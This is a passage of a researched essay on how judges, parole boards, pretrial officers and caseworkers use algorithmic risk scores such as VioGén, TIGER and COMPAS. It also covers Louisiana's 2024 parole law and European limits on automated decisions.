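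A judge's independence also helps less when the score arrives as part of the police's assessment. In 2018, a psychologist in Castellón played recordings of her husband threatening the family to police. VioGén rated the risk as low, and a judge who relied partly on that estimate refused to stop the husband's visits with their two daughters. He killed both girls seven months later. The judge had full legal power to decide otherwise and didn't answer to the police, but the assessment came from officers who rarely changed the software's rating.

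## How judges and officers describe and use the scores

Court records may not show whether a judge ignored a score or weighed it carefully, so researchers have asked officials how they decide and watched them work, mostly in American courts. Many of the judges they met paid the score little attention or mentioned it mainly when it helped them. Staff sometimes changed the recommendation before a judge saw it.

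### Scores that judges never look at

Starting in 2015, the sociologist Angèle Christin studied three criminal courts in the United States and one in France, and interviewed judges, defense lawyers, probation officers and others, according to Stanford News (2017). In *Algorithms in practice*, which compares courts with web newsrooms, Christin calls the gap between the intended and actual effects of algorithms "decoupling." Staff in both places limited an algorithm's effect on their daily work by dragging their feet, gaming it or criticizing it openly.

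In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin draw on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. They trace the resentment they found to fears that the software would make professional skill less necessary and that managers would use it to watch staff. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, recounts that judges in one southern court saw the scores as a check on their discretion and effectively ignored them. The erosion argument expects courts and agencies to press officials to comply. If officials neglect the scores because they fear oversight, that pressure could provoke resistance as well as obedience.

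Pennsylvania's judges ignored their sentencing tool simply because they had no use for it. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. The tool, introduced in July 2020, turns facts such as age and prior convictions into a score from 0 to 18, but the judge never sees it. If the score is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information," which suggests that the judge order a background report on the defendant. If the score is in the middle, the form shows "NA."

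Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was on the form. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Garrett and Monahan found similar gaps in awareness among Virginia's judges. Some of the Pennsylvania judges ordered a background report in every trial case, others almost never did, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. A report can take 60 days or longer, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence could mean extra weeks in jail.

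About half of the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot." But Pruss doesn't think distrust of algorithms explains why judges neglected the tool. Most wanted more data when sentencing, and a slim majority supported risk tools at some stage of a case. Even judges who were enthusiastic about other tools had little use for this one. Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk tools than the rest, so use across the state may be even lower. The commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

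Public opposition had helped make the tool this weak. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 testimonies, most of them hostile, from civil liberties groups, academics and local organizers. It responded by removing the most disputed features, including the display of the score. These critics had no say in individual sentences, but they may have limited the tool's influence more than judges could have by overriding it.

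### A second opinion on a decision already made

DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, in *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the Public Safety Assessment early. The model comes from earlier experiments with trial judges by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich. It holds that judges mostly decide by quick intuition, which slower reasoning can then correct. "Override" here means correcting a hunch, not departing from a tool. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could prompt judges to make that correction.

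The judges who liked the tool most said that it tended to confirm what they had already decided, and they recommended it for younger and less confident colleagues. Judges generally called it "one tool among many." They wanted to know the circumstances behind a record, such as whether someone who kept missing court was also struggling with addiction. Some said they would depart from the recommendation if the case involved a weapon, a mental illness or a frightened victim.

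If judges do decide first, the score is unlikely to change their minds. But a judge who reads the score along with the rest of the file can't easily know what the hunch would have been without it. Judges may also follow a tool without believing in its scores. In a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and others, which Esthappan summarizes, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, while 79 percent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 percent usually decided in line with the tool without usually agreeing with its scores. Some of them may have found the recommended conditions sensible for other reasons. Others may have gone along with a score they doubted, as the erosion argument predicts.

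### Citing the score when it helps

Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West of the United States. The study also included interviews with 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and 50 hours of observation in the Midwestern court.

These judges used the scores selectively. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Williams, found them most useful when they were very high or very low, because a middling score only put the person where she would have expected. Judge Brown said he checked the reasons for a high score to see whether he agreed with it. But when he rushed into court unprepared, he went straight to the score and used it to guess what the prosecutor would ask for, "so that's one less thing that I have to worry about." This fits the premise that workload increases reliance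 on scores, and suggests that the same judge can check the tool carefully in one hearing and rely on it in the next.

Judge Garcia described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, she detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, a fact the score left out. Many of the judges relied mainly on the charge to decide when to set a score aside. This lets them catch what a formula misses, but it can also lead them back to the habits that reformers introduced the tools to change.

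The judges spoke openly about blame. Those in the southern court had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that could put them in it the next day. Judge Hall admitted that when a victim wanted someone locked up and he did not, he justified his decision by telling the victim that the statute and the score had guided it. Albright's model of Kentucky's judges assumes that scores protect judges from blame in this way.

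Most of the hearings that Esthappan observed began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges who departed from a score said they were doing so "despite" it and commented briefly on the case. Esthappan concludes that the tools expand judges' discretion, since a score gives them a respectable reason when they agree with it and is easy to set aside when they don't. In these courtrooms, the judge often made the decision while the score had authority on paper, which is the reverse of what the erosion argument describes.

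Esthappan also argues that judges use scores mainly to justify punitive decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Judge Hall, who gives the clearest account of using a score as cover, used it to defend leniency, and the study doesn't count how often judges cited scores for punitive versus lenient decisions. Judges did describe the imbalance of blame discussed earlier, which would push them toward harsher decisions.

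### Officers who change the recommendation first

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system and visited eight jurisdictions. Twenty-six were supervisors or data analysts in 11 states. The other 48 worked in Virginia and were mostly pretrial officers and their supervisors, but also included 16 public defenders. Virginia's pretrial tool, which is separate from the sentencing tool described earlier, relies partly on an interview with the defendant in jail.

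Officers in Virginia may override the tool's recommendation if they give the court a written reason, but state guidelines tell them not to do so in more than 15 percent of cases. Riley found that they also had less formal methods, and counts these as overrides too:

| What the officer does | Counts toward the 15 percent limit | What the judge can see |
|---|---|---|
| Enters a formal override | Yes | The new recommendation and the reason |
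| Keeps the recommendation but adds facts that argue against it | No | The added facts |
| Changes the answer to a borderline question | No | The answer, but not that it changed |

Riley sorts such behavior by four features: whether rules govern it, whether it leaves a record that identifies the officer, who can see it, and whether it breaks an explicit rule. Limiting formal overrides controls only the most visible kind. One officer described changing answers about employment and drug use for people near the line between release and detention to see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answer.

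Even officers who aren't trying to change a result can produce different scores for the same person. In one office, an officer counted someone as employed at 20 hours of work a week, while a colleague required 30 and did not count odd jobs. Some defendants get no score at all. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported defendants as declining the interview to avoid arranging it. A public defender told Riley that courts then hold the supposed refusal against the client.

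These habits make judges' override rates harder to interpret. Suppose a tool recommends release in 1,000 cases and officers change 150 of those recommendations to detention, the most the guideline allows. A judge who follows the officers' advice every time will have an override rate of zero measured against that advice and 15 percent measured against the tool's. The figures are reversed if the judge follows the tool and releases all 1,000 people.

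In rape cases, one officer recommended no bond whatever the tool advised, so that nobody could blame the agency for a release, and preferred to "let the judge override me." Another never recommended bond for people charged with child sex offenses because of how it would look, although many of them had no criminal record. After prosecutors blamed officers for some of the tool's recommendations, one agency began printing a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect the opinion of anyone who worked there.

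So a score doesn't protect everyone who uses it from blame. Judge Hall could cite a lenient score to an angry victim, but these officers felt exposed by one and wanted the judge to take responsibility. A defendant could then be released without anyone being willing to defend the decision as their own.

Officers sometimes acted out of compassion rather than fear. One wanted to keep homeless heroin users in jail because she thought they would die outside. Her idea of safety differed from the definition used in the tool, which concerns new arrests and missed hearings. Other officers refused to override the tool at all because they believed it works best without interference.

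Brayne and Christin argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organization instead of removing it. Riley's interviews support this, and Pruss found something similar in Pennsylvania, where probation officers in one county recommended specific sentences in their background reports. People still influenced the outcome in these cases, but some of that influence moved from a judge in open court to an employee whose choices the defense may never learn about.

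States can limit this discretion. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centers with a tool that needs no interview. But officers there still write reports on defendants' finances, conduct and history, in which they can argue for or against release. Riley also warns that tighter control means more surveillance of staff and less use of their judgment in unusual cases. If Daniel tells a pretrial officer about his hospital stay, it may help him most if the officer is free to record it.

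### How a score becomes ordinary

A tool can also change what officials think of as risk. DeMichele and colleagues studied courts that had replaced an older tool with the Public Safety Assessment. They found that judges had grown used to the older tool's risk factors and felt disoriented without them, as if the new tool contradicted years of practice. Judges in the hypothetical Court B might resist a new tool for the same reason.

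The change can be an improvement. Another judge, in a city with about 2,500 homeless people, told DeMichele and colleagues that her court used to consider people's jobs and ties to the community but no longer did. She thought the earlier approach had made poor people less likely to be released, and she approved of the new idea of risk that her court had adopted along with the tool.

Opponents of the scores can also help make them routine. Robson (2024) examines detention hearings in New Jersey, where legal advocates oppose the scoring system but find ways to use it for their clients' benefit. A defense lawyer has a strong reason to mention a client's low score. But each time lawyers argue from a score, they reinforce the idea that scores belong at the center of the hearing, which will hurt their next client with a high one.

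Personal relationships can also affect a score's standing with judges, regardless of its accuracy. Judges in the southern court Esthappan studied barely knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, and they doubted the scores more than judges elsewhere did. In another jurisdiction, Riley heard about a pretrial director who brought cake to the judges' meetings and got them to accept written narratives from her supervisors along with the official paperwork.

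None of these routes requires a judge to trust the formula, but each requires people to keep using the score. Pennsylvania's tool never came into regular use. Its advice was vague, appeared on a form that judges found hard to read, and concerned a report that many of them didn't want. Scores seemed most established in courts where someone had a use for them, whether to save time, answer a victim or win an argument.

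The choice of sites may make such courts seem more common than they are. DeMichele and colleagues chose early adopters of the tool, and Riley began with places that had won grants to reduce jail populations and had included risk assessment in their plans. These places are useful for learning what officials do with scores, but not for estimating how many officials do it.

### What caseworkers said when they saw the score

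Officials can report only the influence they notice. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool's advice clearly affected release rates near its cutoff, but no judge could have detected this from a single case. A judge there could honestly have called the score just one tool among many. A study of child-protection staff in Douglas County, Colorado, uses recordings of real discussions, which avoid some of the problems of memory and self-presentation.

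In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which small teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter out-of-home care within two years. Teams with access were supposed to discuss each report before looking at the score, so the transcripts often show what they initially thought.

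Caseworkers accepted scores that matched their own view, and the researchers never saw anyone question one. Middling scores frustrated them. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number," and another called such scores "useless." Judge Williams said something similar about bail. When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually explained it away, saying that it gave too much weight to old reports or alcohol, or missed what was happening in the family now.

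Some of these objections were sound. The score did not use the current report, so it could not reflect a new injury or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. Other objections were based on a misunderstanding. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the formula didn't use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

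The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact colleagues who were already looking into the family. Both changes were toward intervention, which carries less risk of blame. The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but with so few reports this is weak evidence that none exists. A rough calculation from their estimate suggests that the odds of an investigation could still have been three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

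The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. In one meeting, a team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score." The transcripts don't show whether that worry became more common as staff got used to the tool.

A larger experiment found more influence. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a randomized trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received the score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The trial studied supervisors at a later stage of the process, so it doesn't contradict the Colorado transcripts.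 The supervisors could truthfully have said that most scores made no difference to them, because the effect was concentrated among the few children with the highest scores.

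## Laws that make scores binding and laws that protect discretion

Officials can lose authority to a risk score through habit or because a legislature makes the score binding, as Louisiana did for parole in 2024. Other lawmakers and judges have tried to protect officials' discretion by requiring warnings and written reasons and, in Europe, by limiting the decisions that software can make alone.

### Parole prediction before computers

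Parole boards were among the first officials to receive risk scores. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a study of 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons. He recorded 21 facts about each man, including his age, work record, parents' nationality and "social type," such as "hobo" or "farm boy." A man scored a point for each fact that put him in a group that broke parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 points or more, 1.5 percent had broken parole, compared with 76 percent of those with 4 or fewer. Burgess tested his scoring system on the same men he had used to create it, which makes any such system look more accurate than it will be for new prisoners. In 1933 Illinois began employing staff to calculate predictions for its parole board, whose members could use them as they liked.

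The federal parole system made its scores more formal in the 1970s. Researchers studied the parole board's past decisions and found that its members mostly weighed the seriousness of the crime, the risk of another one, and the prisoner's conduct in prison. They then turned that practice into a table. The rows ranked crimes by severity, and the columns sorted prisoners by their Salient Factor Score, a short checklist that relied heavily on criminal record. Each cell gave a range of months to serve. In an early version, someone who had committed a minor crime would normally serve 6 to 10 months with the best score and 12 to 18 months with the worst.

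Congress wrote the guidelines into law in 1976. The board, now called the US Parole Commission, could depart from them for "good cause" if it gave the prisoner specific written reasons. Roughly 80 to 90 percent of its decisions fell inside the guideline range. That rate is closer to the agreement rate among Spanish police than among American bail judges, but it is weak evidence of deference because the researchers had built the table from the board's own past decisions. The range was also several months wide, so officials could disagree about a prisoner without departing from the guidelines. The commission could also revise the table, so its members had control over thresholds that most users of risk scores lack. Congress later abolished federal parole for crimes committed from November 1987 onward.

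### How Louisiana's score reached the parole board

Louisiana has gone back and forth between statistics and human panels for decades. Counsel Stack's *Louisiana Statutes* includes a 1990 pilot program to develop parole criteria from past patterns of reoffending. Justia's *2006 Louisiana Laws* (2006) shows that a later law set up five-person risk review panels that included a psychologist and the prisoner's warden.

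The state's current tool is TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, and the New Orleans outlet Verite News traced its history in April 2025. TIGER grew out of a 2014 federal effort to help states reduce their prison populations. The corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the plan was to use the scores to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them extensive services, such as addiction counseling, therapy and job training.

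Louisiana began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018. This is normalization in the second sense defined earlier, the spread of a score to a decision it was not built for, though its creators seem to have welcomed the change. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) presents parole as one of the tool's main uses. Nordyke had a TIGER score calculated for a 2016 hearing, before the tool was used statewide, and the low result helped win parole for a man who had been in prison since his teens. Law students at the university later cited low scores for their clients. Like the New Jersey defense lawyers described earlier, these advocates helped make the score a normal part of the hearing, which later hurt prisoners with worse scores.

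They also had reason to think TIGER would get more people out. The state's previous tool, LARNA, asked 13 questions and rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium risk. Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who created TIGER with Nordyke, said that under LARNA "almost no one got out," including people who posed little risk. TIGER put most prisoners on the low-risk side. LSU says TIGER is at least 80 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for LARNA, but does not define accuracy.

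Until 2024, board members could grant parole despite the score. In 2021 Alonzo Allen, who was serving 40 years for drug and gun charges, came before the board with a moderate rating. His warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica spoke to him almost four years later, he was driving a truck and had not violated his parole. One success doesn't show that the rating was inaccurate, since many people with moderate ratings stay out of trouble. But the hearing met the conditions for effective authority, because the members heard facts that the formula left out and could act on them.

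Some board members treated the score as binding even before the law required it. Former members told ProPublica that these colleagues refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score.

### What the 2024 law changed

Louisiana's parole statute included the low-risk rating long before TIGER. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 195* (2010) lists it among the conditions, and Justia's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) shows that some prisoners already needed it to be eligible for parole. For most others, it affected only the number of votes required. Under the law in Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020), two members of a three-member panel could grant parole if the prisoner met every condition on a list that included the rating. Otherwise, all three had to agree.

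The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) kept most of that list, including the low-risk rating, but made it a requirement for any grant of parole. It also required a unanimous vote in every case. For most prisoners the change looked like this:

| Prisoner | Before August 2024 | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk rating, other conditions met | Two of three votes | Three of three votes |
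| Moderate or high rating | Three of three votes | No parole, whatever the vote |

Three members who all believed in a prisoner like Allen could no longer release him.

The act bars the board from granting parole to such a prisoner, so a hearing would serve no purpose. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug crimes. He had enrolled in drug treatment, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to him that his moderate rating had made him ineligible for parole. His TIGER score and criminal history resembled Allen's.

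Alexander could do little to improve his rating. Most of the factors TIGER uses come from a prisoner's past, such as the crimes, the age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and it counts nothing a prisoner has done in prison to reform. A broken curfew on parole in the 1990s could matter more than years of good conduct. Even if old violations do predict new crimes, this weighting is harder to defend in a parole rule than in a forecast, because the promise of release is one of the few rewards a prison can offer for good conduct.

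The act also doesn't name TIGER or define the cutoff for "low" risk. It requires a rating from a "validated risk assessment instrument" that the corrections secretary has approved. A new instrument could therefore give thousands of people access to the parole board, or take it away, without another legislative vote. If the state had still been using LARNA, which rated most prisoners as medium risk, the act would have ended parole for most of them.

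Under the rule, a moderate rating blocks release, but the board can still refuse a prisoner with a low one. Tyrone Charles, who was 20 when he was arrested for armed robbery, came before three board members in July 2025 after 30 years in prison. One of them, the former chief of the police department that had investigated the robbery, voted no, which was enough to keep Charles in prison. The act also gives the board more discretion to refuse release. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), members may now withdraw a grant of parole for any reason they think appropriate until the prisoner leaves.

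### Why paroles fell so far

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings when ProPublica first reported on the law, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. A second investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, in January 2026, compared Governor Jeff Landry's first two years with the two years before he took office:

| | Two years before | Landry's first two years |
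|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Hearings that ended in parole | 48% | 26% |

The score doesn't account for all 673 lost paroles. If the board had kept granting parole in 48 percent of hearings, the 714 hearings would have led to about 343 paroles, so fewer hearings would explain 515 of the lost paroles and a stricter board the other 158. If the lower grant rate is applied first, to the earlier number of hearings, fewer hearings explain only 278 and the stricter board 395. Under either calculation, a good part of the decline came from the board's decisions about people whom the score hadn't excluded.

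Several changes made the board stricter. Landry had appointed five of its seven members, and two of them voted for release in about 21 percent of cases, roughly half the rate of the chair, whom Landry's predecessor had appointed. The unanimity rule gave those two more power. If each member of a three-person panel voted yes 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the panel would release 78 of 100 prisoners under a majority rule but only 34 under a unanimity rule. Real members hear the same testimony and often agree, so the effect would be smaller, but unanimity would still reduce releases.

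The number of hearings also fell for reasons other than the score. Prisoners now need three years without a major disciplinary offense instead of one. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, points to a 2017 reform that made more people eligible. Hearings and paroles rose, then dropped once those prisoners were released, because a larger share of the remaining prisoners had violent or sexual offenses. This fits the board's annual reports, which show that the cases it heard had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023.

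The board canceled at least 70 hearings because of the score between August 1 and December 13, 2024, which is the clearest count of the score's own effect. At that pace, the score would have eliminated about 270 hearings by the end of Landry's second year, a quarter of the total decline. The true number could be higher, because many prisoners with moderate ratings would never have had a hearing scheduled, or lower, because some would have failed the other new conditions anyway.

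### The legislators' case and the constitutional objection

State Senator Patrick McMath, the bill's author, told a committee that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved early release, and that he wanted to make the system more efficient. The number of hearings was falling, which undercuts the claim that the backlog was growing. Members may still have been wasting time on hopeless cases, but the law also excluded people like Allen, whose case was not hopeless.

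Landry made a different argument, that early release insults victims and returns unreformed criminals to their neighborhoods. ProPublica responds with state figures showing that 22.2 percent of people released on parole went back to prison within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those who served their full terms. The figures don't settle the dispute, because parole boards try to release the prisoners who pose less risk, and the gap partly reflects whom they chose. But the gap does suggest that the old board could judge prisoners' risk reasonably well, or that parole supervision helped, and either would be a reason to keep parole.

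A stronger argument for the law is consistency. When two board members grant parole half as often as a third member, a prisoner's freedom depends on who hears the case, whereas a fixed cutoff treats everyone with the same rating alike. But the law applied the cutoff only to people with worse ratings. For everyone else, the outcome still depended on who sat on the panel, and the law allowed a single strict member to decide it.

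The constitutional objection is that the law increases punishment retroactively. The US Constitution bars states from increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it, and Alexander committed his crimes when the board could still release him. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that courts and defendants have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of the sentence. A score that good behavior can't lower therefore appears to lengthen the sentence.

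Challenges of this kind are hard to win. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a prisoner must show that a new parole rule creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. Clarke, in *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*, describes a ruling in which the federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana held that Texas might have violated the ban on ex post facto laws. Texas had required two-thirds of the whole board, instead of a simple majority of a panel, to approve parole for certain crimes committed before the change. In *Wallace v. Quarterman* (2008), however, the same court rejected a challenge to that change because its effect on the prisoner was speculative.

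The effect is much less speculative in Louisiana, where the chance of parole for someone with a moderate rating fell to zero. The state could reply that such a person never had a right to parole, only a chance of a unanimous vote, and that a low rating had been an advantage under the statute since at least 2010. No court appears to have ruled on the question by late 2026. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* still included the low-risk condition that summer.

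### Who took the board's authority

One former board member, Keith Jones, asked why the state should have a parole board if a score can take away its power. The loss of authority in Louisiana was greater than any in the court records, but habit, workload and trust in the formula had little to do with it. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that the Senate passed the bill that caused it by 28 votes to 11, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat against. The House approved the bill by 72 to 31, and the governor signed it on March 5, 2024, according to Plural Policy's *SB 5* (2024). Voters know which elected officials made this change and can replace them.

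In that sense, one group of people bound another, and the same politicians were willing to restrict parole without any algorithm. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) describes a companion law that ended parole, with a few exceptions, for crimes committed from August 1, 2024. The risk score is therefore a barrier only for people whose crimes came earlier, a group that will shrink every year. Legislators can also make exceptions. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 245* (2026), which they passed that year, provides for medical parole for permanently disabled and terminally ill prisoners.

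But part of the board's authority didn't pass to anyone. Legislators now decide which groups of prisoners may apply, and the corrections secretary has the power to approve the instrument, but outside clemency and medical release, no official can consider Alexander's record in prison and decide that the rating is wrong about him. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment depends on this kind of loss, because they think people in institutions protect others partly by making allowances that no rule provides for. The score also made the change easier. A bill ending parole for half the state's prisoners would otherwise have had to explain which half, but TIGER had already divided them under a label that sounded scientific.

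Seven national experts told ProPublica that Louisiana is the only state that uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population for parole. But many other states use similar scores in parole decisions, so they already have the ratings they would need to copy the law.

### Michigan's new security scores

Prisons make less visible binding decisions when they assign security levels. On December 1, 2026, the Michigan Department of Corrections began testing a new classification system in selected men's prisons. The department holds about 32,000 people at four general security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. The level determines how freely a prisoner can move, how closely staff watch him and whether he can take certain vocational or college courses, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*.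 Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit that works with agencies in 19 states, helped develop the system.

Violence is the stated reason for the change. Assaults on Michigan prison staff rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, CBS News reported. The department expects the new system to predict future violence about 30 percent more accurately. The Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) described this as a goal of reducing the risk of violence by 30 percent. That is a much more ambitious goal, because better predictions prevent assaults only if staff use them effectively. The 30 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the old system was. If the old system identified 20 of every 100 prisoners who went on to commit violence, a 30 percent improvement could mean that the new one identifies 26.

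Recidiviz says that the system follows fixed rules and doesn't use AI to classify prisoners (Knutsson 2026, *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?*). For human authority, whether staff can overrule the system matters more than whether it uses AI. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the announcement doesn't specify whether they can, which data the system uses or how the department calculated the 30 percent. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Recidiviz says of its separate AI tools for case managers that the case manager "always makes the final call."

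Unlike TIGER, the Michigan system will use current data and update its results continually, so a prisoner's recent good conduct might count. But continual updating could also weaken an override. Suppose a counselor lowers a man's level on Monday because she knows he fought in self-defense. If the software recalculates on Tuesday and still counts the fight, someone has to make the exception again, or the system has to keep the first one in place. If an agency recalculates scores every day but staff review them twice a year, the software will make most of the decisions.

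Classification can also affect release. Hakim Crampton, of the advocacy group Citizens for Prison Reform, told the Daily Press about a young man who was denied parole because the prison had listed him as a gang member. When staff looked again, they found that he had left the gang years before and removed the label. He then joined a program and went home. The parole board could legally have released him earlier despite the prison's label.

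### The warning in the Loomis case

The leading American ruling on risk scores and judicial discretion is *State v. Loomis*, which Wisconsin's highest court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk, the sentencing judge mentioned this in court, and Loomis got six years in prison. He appealed, arguing that he couldn't check COMPAS's secret formula, that it judged him by what other people had done, and that it took his sex into account.

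The court upheld the sentence but ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score only as long as it does not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must warn the judge in writing that the formula is a trade secret, that the scores describe groups instead of individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that its makers did not design it for sentencing, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority defendants too harshly. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, had accused the software of racial bias two months before the ruling.

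The warning is candid, but the experiment with former jurors suggested that it may change what people think of a score without changing what they decide. Judges can also easily meet the requirement to give independent reasons. Nearly every sentencing file contains a criminal record and a description of the offense, and either can support a wide range of sentences. A judge who chose six years because of the score could cite those facts and satisfy an appeals court. The judge might even believe the explanation, since nobody can easily tell which part of a file led to a decision. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge had mentioned the score, and the higher court accepted that other factors would have led to the same result.

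Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The Computing Community Consortium, an American computing research group, later proposed a stricter rule. Its *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) argues that systems with secret inputs or weights should have no role in pretrial detention, sentencing, parole or prison classification, and that the way people take a system's output into account should be public. This openness would help a defense lawyer find an error in the score, which a general warning doesn't do. But it wouldn't have helped Alexander, because even with proof that TIGER had misjudged him, the board couldn't have acted unless his rating changed.

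### Who has to give reasons

A duty to give reasons can protect an official's authority or weaken it, depending on when it applies. The federal parole guidelines required specific reasons for going outside the range, and Kentucky required reasons for rejecting its recommendation, though two words were enough. Such rules create extra work only for officials who disagree. *Loomis*, at least on paper, instead creates extra work for judges who rely on a score, because they have to find other grounds for the sentence.

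Requiring reasons in every case would treat following the matrix and departing from it more equally. If Daniel's judge had to write one sentence about his missed hearing either way, following the matrix would no longer be easier, and the judge would have to find out why he missed it. But this would take time that bail courts don't have, and judges might start to copy a stock sentence into every order. A quicker version would require reasons only when someone has raised a fact that the score leaves out. The judge would then have to respond to Daniel's hospital stay but could sign an ordinary order in a few seconds.

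### European limits on automated decisions

The Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 EU law, governs how police, prosecutors and prisons handle personal data. Article 11 requires member countries to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorizes such decisions and provides safeguards. Those safeguards must include the right to have a person at the agency intervene.

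A European country could therefore pass a law somewhat like Louisiana's, but it would have to let the prisoner ask for human intervention. An official who could only check the arithmetic and apply the same cutoff would probably not be enough. Article 11 is weak because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Spanish police officers can raise a VioGén score and Catalan validators can change a RisCanvi level, so neither system formally decides alone, even if staff accept 95 percent of its results. An agency could try to comply with the article just by adding an official's signature.

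The EU's highest court closed a similar gap in December 2023 in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise each company could say the other was responsible, and the customer would lose the law's protection. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

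This ruling is the closest a major court has come to separating nominal from effective authority. The test is how much the score influences the decision in practice, whatever power the bank employee has in theory. The ruling interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which doesn't apply to police and prisons in their criminal work. But the wording of Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which does apply to them, is close enough that a prisoner's lawyer could ask a court to read it the same way.

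A court that did so would face the measurement problem described earlier, since frequent agreement between scores and decisions doesn't by itself show that the scores influenced the decisions. A prisoner would need evidence that few could produce, such as a sudden change in decisions after the agency moved a cutoff, like the one Hausman found in American immigration detention. A court could instead make the agency, which has the records, show that its staff do more than confirm the result.

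### The AI Act and older checklists

Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which has applied since February 2, 2025, forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts connected with the crime. Most tools used in courts and prisons probably escape the ban because they use convictions and other records of a person's conduct, and because officials add their own assessment.

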